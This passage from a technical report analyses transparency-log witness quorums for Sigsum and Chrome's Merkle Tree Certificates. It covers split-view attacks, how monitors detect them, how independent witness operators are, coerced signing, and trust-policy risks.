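Möller warns against quorums below those in the table, using the example of a quorum of five out of eight witnesses. Suppose five witnesses are honest, which is enough to keep the log running. The operator can show one history to two of them and a different history to the other three. The three dishonest witnesses sign both, so the histories get five and six cosignatures, and a client would accept either. The attack also works if six witnesses are honest, because the operator can show each history to three of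 them and the two dishonest witnesses bring both totals to five. A five-of-eight quorum is therefore safe only if at least seven witnesses are honest.

Smaller quorums can still make sense. Requiring four of six witnesses to sign also protects against one dishonest witness, and it allows one honest witness to be offline at the same time, which requiring five does not. But two dishonest witnesses are then enough to split the log, compared with four when five must sign.

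### Eight of fifteen

In January 2025, Josefsson was writing the release notes for GNU inetutils, a collection of network programs, and wanted to include a Sigsum trust policy. At the time, all the cosignatures on Sigsum's production log came from 15 devices called ArmoredWitnesses, which a team at Google had distributed. Dahlberg suggested that the policy require cosignatures from eight of the 15.

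Möller pointed out that an attacker who controlled the log would need to compromise only one of the 15 witnesses. The attacker shows the public history to seven of the honest witnesses and the victim's history to the other seven. The compromised witness signs both, so each history gets eight cosignatures. Any two groups of eight are guaranteed to share only 2 × 8 − 15 = 1 witness, which may be the dishonest one. With a quorum of nine, any two groups would share at least three witnesses, so the system would withstand two dishonest ones.

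Josefsson thought that more than 25 lines of keys would make his announcement hard to read, so he proposed listing five of the devices and requiring signatures from three. That rule has the same weakness. If one of the five is dishonest, an attacker can split the four honest devices into two pairs and use the dishonest one to complete both groups of three.

Möller nevertheless accepted eight of 15 as a reasonable starting point. He thought the easiest way to attack the devices was through their software updates, and that such an attack could compromise all of them as easily as one. Even a quorum of 15 would not help against that attack.

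Dahlberg replied to Möller that the rule was meant for users verifying a download, and that a monitor given the same policy should behave differently.

### Detecting the split afterwards

A monitor can require more cosignatures than a client does. If the client requires k and the monitor requires j from the same list of n witnesses, the two groups share at least k + j − n witnesses. With 15 witnesses, a client that requires eight and a monitor that requires 12, the overlap is at least five, so the operator needs five dishonest witnesses instead of the one it would need if both required eight. A high quorum is less of a problem for a monitor, because when a few witnesses are offline it only has to wait or investigate, while a client could not install an update.

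The monitor can also ask every witness for the latest checkpoint it has signed, and compare each one with its own copy of the log. One honest witness on the victim's history is then enough to expose the split. In the four-entry example, that witness would return abcx, or a later checkpoint that extends it, and the root would not match the monitor's entries. The victim's checkpoint has k cosignatures, and at most f come from dishonest witnesses, so at least one comes from an honest witness if

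k > f.

The log must still work when dishonest witnesses refuse to sign, so k can be at most n − f. Together these conditions require only n > 2f, so nearly half the witnesses can be dishonest. With 15 witnesses, a quorum of eight tolerates seven dishonest ones, the maximum for any quorum size. The majority rule that Dahlberg suggested is therefore a weak way to prevent a split view but a good way to ensure that one is detected.

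For a list of 15 witnesses, the number of dishonest ones an attacker needs depends on the quorum as follows:

| Quorum | To get two histories past a client and a monitor with this quorum | To hide the split from a monitor that checks every witness | To stop the log by refusing to sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| 11 | 7 | 11 | 5 |
| 12 | 9 | 12 | 4 |
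| 15 | 15 | 15 | 1 |

Meiklejohn and colleagues observe that if a client requires every witness to sign, a split view cannot succeed as long as at least one witness is honest. But any one witness can then block every release by not signing.

Detection comes only after the victim has accepted X. It may still deter an operator with a reputation to lose, or an attacker who needs to stay hidden for months. It does little against someone who needs to succeed only once, for example with firmware that permanently disables a rival's chips.

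The weaker condition also assumes that monitors know every witness clients rely on and can reach each one by a route the attacker doesn't control. Each witness must show monitors the same record it uses when deciding what to sign. If a witness doesn't answer, monitors must treat the silence as a possible sign of a split. Otherwise, the attacker could succeed by blocking their connections to the honest witnesses that signed the victim's history.

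### Do witnesses publish what they sign?

Witnesses do not yet have a standard way to give monitors their cosignatures. *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* gives each witness one address for submitting checkpoints and another for reading, but the only request it defines is for a new cosignature. The section on how monitors should retrieve cosignatures is marked "TBD". It suggests that a log could collect extra cosignatures in the background and serve them to monitors. A dishonest log would leave out any that exposed it, though their absence might raise suspicion. If a log can't collect extra cosignatures, witnesses might have to deal with monitors directly, but the protocol is meant to avoid overloading witnesses.

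Monitors could get part of the way there with the existing request, because anyone with a checkpoint that the log has signed may submit it. Suppose an honest witness has signed abcx, and a monitor holds the public checkpoint for A, B, C, D, E. The monitor could

1. submit the public checkpoint with an old size of 0,
2. receive a refusal that gives the witness's current size, 4,
3. build a consistency proof from size 4 to size 5 using its own copy of the entries,
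4. submit the checkpoint again with this proof.

A witness that had signed abcd would accept the proof and return a cosignature. The witness that signed abcx would refuse, because the proof doesn't start from its root. The refusal isn't signed, so the monitor would have only a warning until the witness's operator handed over the stored checkpoint. If the witness had signed a history longer than the public one, the monitor would have to wait for the public log to reach that length.

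There is a more direct method for the ArmoredWitness devices. The software documentation *api* (2025) describes a distributor, a server that collects and republishes cosigned checkpoints. Anyone can request the latest checkpoint that a particular witness has signed for a particular log, which is what the weaker condition requires. The distributor can also return a checkpoint with at least a given number of signatures. This is useful to a client, but it wouldn't reveal a split because the response contains only one history. The distributor's operator can't forge a cosignature but could withhold one.

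Monitoring software also has to use this information. In the manual for its own monitoring program, Sigsum (2025) warned that the program was unfinished, did not verify cosignatures and kept no record between runs, and it repeated the warning for the later version 0.13.1. An operator could deceive such a monitor without any dishonest witnesses by showing the log containing X to every client and witness and giving only the monitor a copy without X. The monitor's copy would have no cosignatures, but the program wouldn't check for them.

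### Policies built from groups

A Sigsum policy can sort witnesses into named groups, each with its own rule, such as "two of these three", "any" or "all". The operator can split the log if two sets of witnesses that each satisfy the policy have no witnesses in common, or if the witnesses they share could all be dishonest. Under a plain k-of-n rule, a split is impossible exactly when 2k − n > f, where f is the maximum number of dishonest witnesses.

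It is easy to fail this test by accident. Giulio, a developer working on a browser extension that checks the code of web applications, sketched a policy in 2025 with three X witnesses, three Y witnesses and one Z witness. For one of the logs, a checkpoint was acceptable with cosignatures from two X witnesses and any Y witness, or from Z alone. Those two options have no witness in common, so the operator could show one history to Z and another to all the others. All seven witnesses could be honest and the split would still succeed. (He described the format as exploratory.)

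If the policy required both options instead of either, any two acceptable sets would share Z and at least one X witness, so the operator would need both to be dishonest. The Y witnesses would add nothing to this overlap, because Y1 could sign one history and Y2 the other. However, Z could stop the log on its own by not signing.

Giulio also asked why Sigsum applies one quorum rule to all the logs in a policy instead of giving each log its own. With separate rules, every log's rule would have to pass the test, because an attacker could choose the log with the weakest rule.

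### Clients and monitors with different lists

Software makers may choose different witnesses, and their lists will change over time. Alpos, Cachin and colleagues (2019), in *Asymmetric Distributed Trust*, study quorums among participants who don't all trust the same parties. For simple quorums, the earlier calculation changes only slightly. If the client requires k signatures, the monitor requires j, and their lists together contain u different witnesses, the two groups of signers share at least k + j − u witnesses, which must be greater than f.

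Suppose the client and the monitor each list ten witnesses and require seven:

| Witnesses on both lists | Different witnesses in total | Smallest possible overlap | Dishonest witnesses allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| 9 | 11 | 3 | 2 |
| 8 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 14 | 0 | A split works even if all are honest |

In the last row, no witness has to sign twice, even though more than half of each list is shared. The client's quorum could consist of the four witnesses that only it lists and three of the shared ones, and the monitor's could consist of its own four and the other three shared ones.

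Sigsum's named policies make it easier for everyone to use the same witness list. Rudberg explains that users previously often had to copy a policy from a project's instructions and might end up with the wrong one. Sigsum's tools now include ready-made policies that users select by name. Sigsum won't change a policy after releasing it, so that old proofs remain valid, and will publish new witness lists under new names. Old and new lists will therefore be in use at the same time. A monitor that applied only the newest policy could miss a split aimed at a client with an older one, so it has to check each policy separately.

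### Counting owners instead of devices

All these calculations assume that each of the n witnesses would have to be corrupted separately. Suppose a client lists ten witnesses and requires seven to sign, which should allow for three dishonest ones. One company runs four of the witnesses, and six other organisations run one each. If the company turns dishonest, or a court orders it to cooperate, the log operator has four witnesses that will sign both histories. The operator can then show one history to three of the other witnesses and the second history to the remaining three, so each history gets seven cosignatures. The company could also stop the log by switching off its four witnesses, since only six would remain.

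The client can fix this by putting the company's four witnesses in a group that counts as one vote. That leaves seven voters, and according to Möller's table, a quorum of five allows for two dishonest owners. The company could no longer split or stop the log, even with the help of one other owner.

The number of the company's witnesses that must sign also matters. If any one of the four could cast the company's vote, the operator could show abcd to one and abcx to another, and an honest company would have voted for both. Requiring three of the four prevents this, because any two sets of three share at least two witnesses. The company can also still vote if one machine fails.

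By this count, the 15 devices in the 2025 example have one vote between them. transparency.dev calls the Google team behind them a single "reputational unit", although different people keep the devices in different places. Having 15 devices helps if one breaks or is stolen, but not if someone compromises the team that writes their software.

The same problem can exist among companies that look separate. Sigsum's first named policy for real use lists witnesses from three companies, and Rudberg notes that all three have the same parent. Witnesses may also need to count as one if a single government, or a group of allied governments, could order them all to sign. Whoever configures a client needs to know who controls each witness to group them correctly.

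## Which witnesses exist today, and how independent are they?

Four organisations run nearly all of the known public witnesses, and only one of the four has witnesses in a policy for production use.

| Operator and witness | Parent company | Based in | Software | Status | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasklar Teknik | Amagicom (probably) | Sweden | litewitness (probably) | Production | February 2026 |
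| Mullvad VPN | Amagicom (probably) | Sweden | Unconfirmed | Production | February 2026 |
| Tillitis | Amagicom (probably) | Sweden | Unconfirmed | Production | February 2026 |
| Google: 15 ArmoredWitness devices | Alphabet | United States | ArmoredWitness firmware | Cosigning Sigsum's production log | January 2025 |
| Google: Little Garden | Alphabet | United States | OmniGCP | Test | April 2026 |
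| Google: Ring any bells? | Alphabet | United States | OmniGCP | Staging | April 2026 |
| Google: production witness | Alphabet | United States | Unconfirmed | In preparation | April 2026 |
| Geomys: Navigli | None known | Unconfirmed | Sunlight | Staging | Undated |
| IPng Networks: Kladje | None known | Switzerland | OmniWitness | Test | Undated |
| IPng Networks: Krabbel | None known | Switzerland | OmniWitness | Staging | Undated |
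| IPng Networks: Paraaf | None known | Switzerland | Unconfirmed | Under construction | Undated |

Sigsum's test policies list a few more witnesses for development, including one on the project's own domain.

A staging witness behaves much like a production one but gets new software first, and nobody is on call if it fails at night. Google monitors its staging witness without paging staff. According to Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness*, Geomys does the same, and its witness is fairly likely to hit bugs because it runs the latest development version.

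IPng makes the longest commitment. According to IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency*, it will support its two running witnesses until December 2029 and extend that date every year. It has tested Krabbel with 600 requests per second and 50,000 logs. But IPng replaces the witnesses' keys every year, so a client with a fixed list of keys would soon stop recognizing them. Sigsum never changes a named policy after releasing it, so it would have to publish a new policy after each key change.

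A client that accepts only production witnesses must currently rely on a single owner. If all four owners offered production witnesses and each had one vote, a client could require three of the four votes and, according to Möller's table, withstand one dishonest owner.

### The first production policy

That owner's witnesses appear in the policy sigsum-generic-2025-1, which the Sigsum developers released in December 2025 with version 0.13.0 of their tools. Sigsum (2025) describes it as the first built-in policy that uses production logs and witnesses. It accepts logs from Glasklar Teknik, where the Sigsum team works, and Mullvad, which sells a VPN service. It lists one witness each from Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad and Tillitis, which makes the TKey.

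Rudberg calls the shared parent company a weakness and expects later policies to add more independent witnesses. He doesn't name the parent, but Cure53 (2021), a security firm that tested Mullvad's systems, identified Mullvad's owner as Amagicom AB. Unless Mullvad's owner has changed since, Amagicom is the parent of all three.

Since the same group of companies runs both logs, its parent company could in principle order the creation of two versions of a log and have all three witnesses cosign both. The Swedish government might be able to order the same thing. An attacker would still need a software project's signing key to have anything to hide in the second version.

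Rudberg doesn't give the policy's quorum, though anyone with the Sigsum tools can print it. If two of the three witnesses are enough, an intruder who breaks into only Glasklar and takes both the log key and the witness key can split the log. Requiring all three would prevent this, but a fault at one company could then hold up every release, and neither rule protects against the parent company.

Rudberg suggests that a stronger policy released in 2026 might be called sigsum-generic-2026-1. Sigsum doesn't appear to have announced such a policy. The manual page for version 0.14.1 of the tools, which was out by June 2026, explains how to list the built-in policies but doesn't name them (Sigsum, 2026).

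### From OmniWitness to 15 devices

Google's TrustFabric team, which also develops the company's certificate-log software, started the first sizeable witness network with a program called OmniWitness. It could follow any log that used the common checkpoint format, and volunteers helped to run it. According to transparency.dev, the network covered

- the Go Checksum Database,
- Sigsum,
- Sigstore, which records signatures on open-source software,
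- Android Binary Transparency, for builds of Google's phone system,
- LVFS, which distributes firmware updates to Linux users,
- the firmware log for ArmoredWitness, the team's next project.

The volunteers' machines were hard to keep in sync. Every machine needed an update whenever the team fixed the software or added a log, and the team wanted these updates to happen more predictably.

The team therefore built ArmoredWitness, a small device that a custodian plugs in and leaves running. The circuit design and software are open source. Anyone can rebuild the firmware from source code and compare the result with the official version, and the team records its releases in a transparency log. When the device starts, it verifies each layer of its software, beginning with code built into the chip. Fifteen custodians received devices.

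All 15 devices count as one reputational unit because their custodians don't write the firmware. transparency.dev argues that spreading the devices around still reduces the risk of someone coercing the team. But if an attacker made the team issue new firmware, someone would have to spot the bad release in the firmware log.

The devices' current status is unclear. Google's April 2026 list of TrustFabric witnesses contained two cloud services and none of the devices. OmniWitness, the software the volunteers ran, is still in use at IPng.

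### How a log finds its witnesses

To get a cosignature, a log needs the witness's address, and the witness needs the log's name and public key. If 100 logs each used 20 witnesses, their operators would have to make 2,000 separate arrangements. witness-network.org replaces most of these with shared lists. A log operator applies once to join a list, and every witness that subscribes to the list accepts the log after its next update.

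There are separate lists for testing and staging. One staging list is for up to 4,000 logs, and a larger one is apparently for up to 40,000 logs and 100 requests per second. A log on the smaller staging list can request cosignatures from Google, Geomys and IPng. Google hasn't subscribed to the larger one, which leaves IPng and probably Geomys.

The people who maintain the lists can't forge a cosignature, because each witness has its own key and its own record of what it has signed. But they could interrupt the service by removing a log or entering the wrong key for it, because witnesses would then refuse its checkpoints. IPng's test witness fetches the lists every three minutes, its staging witness every 17, Geomys' every 15, and Google's several times a day, so one mistake would affect all of them within hours.

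If a witness deletes its record of a log when the log disappears from a list, an attacker who controls the list could also exploit this. The attacker could remove a log, wait for the witness to delete its record, then add the log again and present a different history. A witness should therefore keep its record of a log permanently. Log operators don't have to depend entirely on the lists, since Google, for one, also accepts direct requests.

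The witnesses also share software. TrustFabric wrote OmniWitness, and OmniGCP appears to be a version of OmniWitness for Google's cloud. Valsorda, of Geomys, designed Sunlight and maintains Torchwood, a collection of tools that includes litewitness. The Sigsum team at Glasklar publishes scripts for installing litewitness. So two groups of programmers probably wrote the software for all four owners' witnesses.

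A flaw in OmniWitness could affect Google and IPng at the same time, and a client that required three of four owners could withstand only one failure. In version 1.6.0 of its installation scripts, Sigsum told all users to upgrade Torchwood because of bugs in the relay program and in a tool for managing witnesses, but didn't explain how serious the bugs were. More people examine shared code, and one fix helps everyone, but clients would be safer if some witnesses used independently written software.

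New operators may well choose the same programs, because they are the easiest to install. In July 2025, *Sunlight v0.5.0, and a recruitment drive* (Valsorda, 2025) announced an experimental witness inside Sunlight, which some operators already used for certificate logs. Those operators could now run a witness without learning a new system. IPng uses Sunlight for some of its certificate logs but chose OmniWitness for its witnesses.

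### Who checks cosignatures now

A cosignature protects users only if their software requires it. OmniWitness followed some large logs, but the programs relying on those logs did not necessarily check cosignatures. Most known cases where users can check them are small open-source projects.

To verify a release of age, Valsorda's file encryption program, a user downloads it with its proof of logging and runs Sigsum's verification tool. The instructions now use the policy sigsum-generic-2025-1. For version 1.2.1, users had to paste in a policy that listed one log and required signatures from two witnesses. The log and one of those witnesses were on the same Sigsum domain, so the new policy is an improvement despite the common parent.

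Some GNU software also comes with Sigsum proofs. Josefsson, whose inetutils policy appeared in the previous section, announced a GNU libtasn1 release that includes them (*sigsum proofs in GNU libtasn1 release*, 2025). For both age and the GNU programs, checking the proof is an extra step, and a user who skips it gets no protection from the witnesses.

The Geomys directory of encryption keys uses witnesses too. Valsorda originally forgot to make the monitoring mode check whether a checkpoint was recent, which left it open to the slow-down attack. He fixed this in about 15 lines of code by checking the times in the cosignatures. To limit the load on witnesses, the log publishes at most one checkpoint per second, and only one per day if nothing has changed. At that daily rate, a thousand logs with no new entries would send each witness one request every 86 seconds on average.

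A larger group of users may follow. *Sigsum verifier in TypeScript* (Giulio, 2025) describes a program that checks Sigsum proofs in the browser. Giulio wrote it for WEBCAT, a Freedom of the Press Foundation project, and expected to use it in a beta release within a few months. A browser extension could check proofs automatically, so users wouldn't have to remember to do it.

### Merkle Tree Certificates

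Google plans to make Chrome check cosignatures on the certificates that identify websites. Cosignatures would then reach far more people than through all the projects above, though Google's main reason for the plan is that quantum-resistant signatures are large.

DeBlasio (2025), who manages Chrome's network security team, says in the talk *Merkle Tree Certificates* that a signature with P-256, a common scheme today, takes 64 bytes, while one with ML-DSA-44 takes 2,420. A website's certificate typically contains one signature from the certificate authority (CA) and two from certificate logs. Switching to ML-DSA-44 would increase the size of these three signatures from 192 bytes to 7,260 in total, and the server sends them whenever a browser opens a new connection.

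At present, a CA signs a certificate and submits it to logs that other organisations usually run. With Merkle Tree Certificates, the CA runs its own log and works in a different order:

1. It confirms that the applicant controls the website's domain.
2. It adds an entry to its log with the domain, the dates of validity and a hash of the website's public key.
3. It signs a checkpoint, which can cover many new certificates at once.
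4. It sends the new entries or the checkpoint to outside cosigners and collects their cosignatures.
5. It gives the website a certificate containing an inclusion proof, its own signature and the cosignatures.

The browser verifies the inclusion proof and then checks that the parties it requires have signed. DeBlasio estimates that entries would be 11 times smaller than today's, and 100 times smaller than entries in today's format with post-quantum signatures, because they contain no signatures or full public keys. Monitors would also have less to download, because each certificate would be in one log instead of several.

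An up-to-date browser could do without signatures in most connections. The CA regularly designates a checkpoint as a landmark, perhaps every hour. Google's servers validate the landmarks and send their root hashes to Chrome in advance, so the website only has to send an inclusion proof. For a log of four million certificates, that proof would be 22 hashes, or 704 bytes. The website still needs a standalone certificate with signatures to use until the next landmark appears, and for browsers that don't yet have that landmark.

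The Google Chrome team's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) claims that a CA can't issue one of these certificates without including it in a public tree. This claim depends on the outside cosigners, because a dishonest CA could produce a valid inclusion proof from a tree it keeps private, like the branch with X in the four-entry example.

### The cosigners Chrome will require

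Outside cosigners can be witnesses or mirrors. Unlike a witness, a mirror downloads every entry and makes its copy public, so monitors can still read the log if the CA's own server fails or refuses to answer. In the October 2025 talk, DeBlasio presented four possible rules:

| Rule | Cosignatures required | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the current policy for certificate logs | Two independent mirrors | Most similar to today's system |
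| Count the CA's own log as one copy | One independent mirror | CAs must publish their logs |
| Have Chrome cosign | Chrome | Smallest certificates, but no mirrors from outsiders that aren't CAs |
| Use browser makers' mirrors | One or two from those mirrors | No mirrors from other organisations |

Chrome chose to count the CA's log as one copy. Under the plan in *Welcome to mtcs@* (DeBlasio, 2026), a standalone certificate will need signatures from the CA and from a mirror run by a different organisation. For landmarks, Google's servers will check that other organisations have mirrored the log, and the browser will rely on that check. DeBlasio cautions that none of this is final.

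He believes the rule will give about as much transparency as Certificate Transparency does today. That seems right for honest failures, because two organisations will publish every entry. The rule looks slightly weaker against a deliberate attack, because an attacker would need the keys of one CA and one mirror, instead of one CA and two logs as it does today. The browser would accept any mirror on Chrome's list, so the attacker could pick the least secure, and a longer list would give it more to choose from. The new system improves on today's in one respect, since the browser will get a proof that the certificate is in the log instead of a promise to add it.

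The rule doesn't prevent a split view even if every mirror is honest. A dishonest CA could send A, B, C, D to one mirror and A, B, C, X to another. Each would cosign the only history it had received, and a browser would accept either. But the second mirror would publish X, so anyone comparing the mirrors would find it. Chrome plans to monitor the mirrors for this kind of inconsistency.

### Who can apply, and when

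| Stage | Planned time | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Under way | Chrome and Cloudflare, with an ordinary certificate backing up every connection |
| Test programme | Applications from July 2026 | Organisations with a root CA or certificate log in Chrome |
| Phase 2 | January to March 2027 | Certificate-log operators that had a log Chrome considered usable before 1 February 2026 |
| Phase 3 | July to September 2027 | Other CAs, under rules that Google will finalise early in phase 2 |

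Phase 1 uses only the certificates without signatures, so it doesn't test outside mirrors. For the test programme, *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store* (Clements, 2026) asks each participant to run a mirror that all the CAs in the test can use. Chrome will monitor whether each mirror is online at least 99% of the time over 30 days, which allows 7.2 hours of downtime, and whether its availability falls below 99.9% on more than three days in a row. Participants face no penalty for missing these targets during the test. Chrome won't accept the test keys in production, so participants will have to create new ones.

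Google plans to use its control of Chrome to recruit mirror operators. DeBlasio says too few organisations have wanted to run certificate logs because they get little in return. Google will therefore expect every CA to run a mirror for the others, at least initially, and CAs will have a strong reason to comply if they want Chrome to accept their new certificates. Google is also considering letting prospective CAs prove their reliability by running a mirror first.

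By early August 2026, two outside organisations had applied to join the test, TrustAsia on 24 July and Geomys on 31 July, according to *First External Operators Apply to Chrome's Post-Quantum Certificate Test Program* (Ivezic, 2026). Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit CA, plans a staging system for late 2026 and a production-ready one in 2027. These dates could slip because the technical standard is still changing, and a July revision altered the structure of the tree.

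### How many new cosigners, and for which logs?

Phase 2 will probably add only a handful of owners to the four in the first table, because applicants must already have run a certificate log. Google, Geomys and IPng run such logs, but they already have witnesses. TrustAsia would be new and is based in Shanghai, so a Western government would find it hard to compel. Let's Encrypt and DigiCert are other plausible additions. Phase 3 could bring dozens more if most CAs join and Chrome still expects them to run mirrors.

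The new cosigners would have different owners, but all would depend on Google, which decides whom to admit to Chrome's list. Ivezic welcomes the variety of organisations taking part but thinks it leaves this concentration of power unresolved. Controlling the list wouldn't let Google forge a mirror's signature, and clients other than Chrome could choose their own mirrors. But if Google removed a CA from its programme, that CA would have less reason to keep its mirror running.

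The mirrors won't necessarily cosign anything except certificate logs. Chrome plans to require that each mirror be usable by all other CAs, but this requirement doesn't cover logs of software or encryption keys. Supporting those logs would take little technical work, because the mirrors will follow a C2SP specification for transparency logs in general, though their storage might need to change. Chrome expects certificate entries to remain available for at least 14 days after the certificate expires, and new certificates will last at most 47 days. A mirror that deleted entries on this schedule wouldn't suit a software log that people might need to consult years later. Running an ordinary witness alongside the mirror would avoid the problem, since a witness stores only the latest checkpoint.

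Giving CAs an incentive to witness other kinds of logs is harder. A CA that mirrors other CAs' logs gets access to Chrome's users, but it gets nothing similar for cosigning somebody's software releases. Google, Geomys and IPng have set up witnesses for other people's logs without being required to, which suggests that at least some of the newcomers would too. IPng calls its witnesses a courtesy to other developers and runs them on a best-effort basis. Google is the only one of the three that invites log operators to discuss a service agreement.

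## What can still go wrong when enough witnesses have signed?

A full quorum shows only that certain keys signed a checkpoint. An attacker can force or trick the owners of those keys into signing, or change the client's policy so that other keys count toward the quorum. The attacker can also exploit something the witnesses don't check, such as whether anyone can read the entries.

### Ordering a witness to sign twice

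Suppose a witness has signed the public checkpoint with root abcd, and a court orders its owner to also sign the victim's checkpoint, abcx. If the key is an ordinary file, the owner's staff can copy it to a second machine that has no record of the log. That machine will sign abcx as the first checkpoint it has received. As with an order to a log operator, nobody has to write new software.

It is unsettled whether a court could order this. In the 2016 dispute between Apple and the FBI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, treated forced signing as a free-speech question. Many prominent cryptographers signed its brief, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Apple/FBI* (2016), but the case ended without a ruling. The argument seems to fit witnesses well. Under *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, a timestamped cosignature is a statement that the signed root belongs to the largest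 consistent tree the witness has seen from the log, so an owner who signs both branches is making a false statement. The free-speech defence would help only in countries whose courts accept it.

With ten witnesses and a quorum of seven, a split view requires at least four witnesses to sign both histories. A government that can compel at most three of the owners needs another government's help or has to break into other witnesses' systems. Ford, one of CoSi's designers, suggested a mixed group of witnesses for this purpose. According to SC Magazine, it might include the EFF, the American Civil Liberties Union, software companies, corporate customers and other governments. The first two are American, so adding organisations doesn't necessarily add jurisdictions. A company with its headquarters in one country and its servers in another may have to obey orders from both.

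Stolen witness keys are also hard to notice. Transparency.dev's *Hardening Witnesses with Confidential Computing* explains that outsiders can check a log's promises against its current contents, but witnesses keep no history of the checkpoints they have signed. A thief can use the key on another machine without leaving a trace on the witness's own. Anyone who finds two checkpoints for the same log with the same size but different roots, both cosigned with the key, can prove that someone misused it. A witness could make misuse easier to detect by publishing everything it signs, since any cosignature missing from its list would be suspicious.

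Stopping a log is easier than splitting it. In the same group of ten, a government only has to keep four witnesses from signing, which it can do by imposing sanctions, seizing servers or cutting network connections. It doesn't need secrecy or a false statement. The damage is smaller, though, because clients can still check existing proofs offline unless they require recent cosignatures, and only new releases have to wait.

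An honest mistake can have the same effect. Suppose a log restores an old backup and five witnesses sign each of the resulting branches. All ten then correctly refuse to switch branches, and neither branch can reach seven cosignatures. Under the July 2026 draft standard for the certificates that DeBlasio presented, the certificate authority (CA) would handle this kind of deadlock by continuing in a new log while browser makers investigate. A software log could be replaced in the same way, but only if its clients already accepted the replacement or received a new policy.

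### What secure hardware protects

Many organisations keep signing keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs on request but never reveals the key. Möller points out that an intruder who controls the attached computer can still make the module sign anything. The module only stops the intruder from taking the key and using it later. His TKey program for logs also requires a consistency proof, but the witness version doesn't exist yet.

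The ArmoredWitness devices are designed to protect the whole witness. Cutter and Hurst explain in *Global Consistency for AKD* that the ArmoredWitness team started from the USB Armory, a small open-design computer, removed the parts it didn't need and added power through the network cable. A secure chip protects the keys, and anyone can rebuild the firmware from source. These measures protect against intruders, thieves and hidden code, but the team can still publish new firmware.

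Confidential computing attempts something similar on rented cloud servers. In the prototype that Transparency.dev describes, the protection works as follows:

1. An AMD processor isolates the virtual machine from the rest of the server and signs a statement confirming this.
2. Google's system image starts the witness program and gives it a token containing the program's hash.
3. Google's key service, which generated the witness's key, lets the program use it only if the hash matches the approved one.
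4. An automated job on GitHub publishes the access rules and audit logs, so outsiders can see which program may use the key and read its source code.

Adit claims in *Confidential computing* that neither the cloud provider nor the operator can tamper with the key. Transparency.dev is more cautious. It says users still have to trust AMD and Google, though they would probably trust those companies more than a typical witness operator. Both companies are American, so one government could order both to cooperate. The operator also writes the access rules and could give a different program access to the key. The published audit logs should reveal the change, but perhaps only after that program has produced a false signature.

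The witness's records need as much protection as its key. The prototype keeps them in Google's cloud storage. Anyone who could restore an older record could make the approved program sign a second branch without changing its code.

The signed statement also doesn't show that the program or processor is free of flaws. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) warns that such statements can't rule out vulnerabilities or backdoors. Unmitigated Risk (2026) supports the technology but says that the list of known vulnerabilities in it grows every year and that the system for checking the statements doesn't work at scale.

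None of these protections stops an owner who replaces the device under orders. Even if the key depends on the exact program and device, as it does on the TKey, so that a modified program can't use the old key, the owner can announce that the device has failed and publish a new key that is stored in a file on an ordinary computer. Witness owners sometimes have to replace hardware and change keys, so the announcement would look routine. In *TKey sign-if-logged pre-release*, Möller (2026) wishes the TKey could prove to others that a key belongs to a genuine device running a particular program. Without such proof, clients that add the new key to their policies have to trust the owner's claim about where it is kept.

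### Replacing the trust policy

An attacker who can change the client's policy doesn't need any real witnesses. They can create a log key and three witness keys in a few minutes, list them in a false policy, and sign whatever they like. The client will find every signature valid and the quorum complete, and the real witnesses won't see any of it.

The risk depends on how the policy reaches the client. The instructions for one inetutils release have users download the policy from the GNU website, so anyone who controls that page can choose the witnesses. Sigsum's built-in policies avoid the download, but Rudberg notes that an installed policy file overrides a built-in policy with the same name. An attacker who can add one file to the right directory can therefore change which policy "sigsum-generic-2025-1" refers to without changing the command the user types. Someone with that much access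 could probably replace the verification program too.

Even without an attacker, a client for Sigstore's log in some cases fetched the log's public key from the log's own server. A dishonest server could have supplied a false key along with false entries. *Print message when verifying with old TUF targets*, a note on a code change, describes how the developers stopped the client from fetching the key this way. The client now takes the keys only from a repository protected by The Update Framework, a system for distributing signed files.

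Möller's sign-if-logged program, which lets systems that can check only signatures benefit from a log, ties the policy to the signing key. The TKey derives the key from

- its own device secret and the program's hash,
- the type of signature,
- the full trust policy,
- the keys of everyone allowed to submit entries.

If an attacker substitutes a weaker policy, the device derives a different key, and systems that trust the old key reject the device's signatures. Legitimate policy changes also change the key, so adding a better witness means distributing a new public key to every system. Möller advises generating all the submitters' keys in advance, with a few spares. This approach only moves the problem, because somebody still decides which public keys those systems accept.

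A client could also treat a new policy like any other signed item and require proof that it was logged under the old policy. A false policy would then have to appear where monitors could see it. This wouldn't protect a device that shipped with a false policy, or one whose owner can write directly to its storage.

### Retired witnesses and old proofs

Policies have to change when witnesses shut down, and this can break proofs that were valid when they were made. Tillitis, which makes the TKey, stores a proof for each device so that a buyer can check it with a program called tkey-verify. In *Handle historical Sigsum policies*, mchack-work describes a device whose proof depends on one witness. The witness later shuts down, and Tillitis removes it from the policy. Someone then buys the device, and the check fails even though nothing is wrong with the device.

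Tillitis could keep the old policy, label it with the dates when it applied, and use it only for proofs from that period. But the signer supplies the time, so a thief who obtains a retired witness's key can sign a new checkpoint with an old date. The thief would also need the log's key and enough other witnesses to complete the old quorum, which is easier if several have retired. Owners should therefore destroy a witness's key when they retire the witness.

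Adding witnesses to a policy can also make old proofs fail verification. In a February 2025 exchange on the Sigsum mailing list, another participant advised Josefsson to create a new policy file instead of updating the one he had published. Josefsson asked whether he could edit the old file if he only added to it. The reply was that this would be fine if his published proofs also satisfied the new policy, which they might not. Even if a new policy lists all the old witnesses, its quorum may require cosignatures from witnesses that didn't exist when the log issued the old proofs.

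The log can often replace an old proof with a new one. The entry stays in the same position, so the log only has to supply an inclusion proof for a recent checkpoint with cosignatures from current witnesses. Giulio's *Temporal guarantees of Sigsum proofs* mentions this possibility for witness changes. It works only while the log still runs, and somebody has to deliver the new proof to the client, so a device that sits in a box for five years has only the old one.

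### Old but valid checkpoints

An attacker who controls a client's connection can withhold the log's new data without forging anything. A client that has Monday's checkpoint, signed by a full quorum of witnesses, won't know that the log published an urgent fix on Tuesday, or a notice withdrawing an approval.

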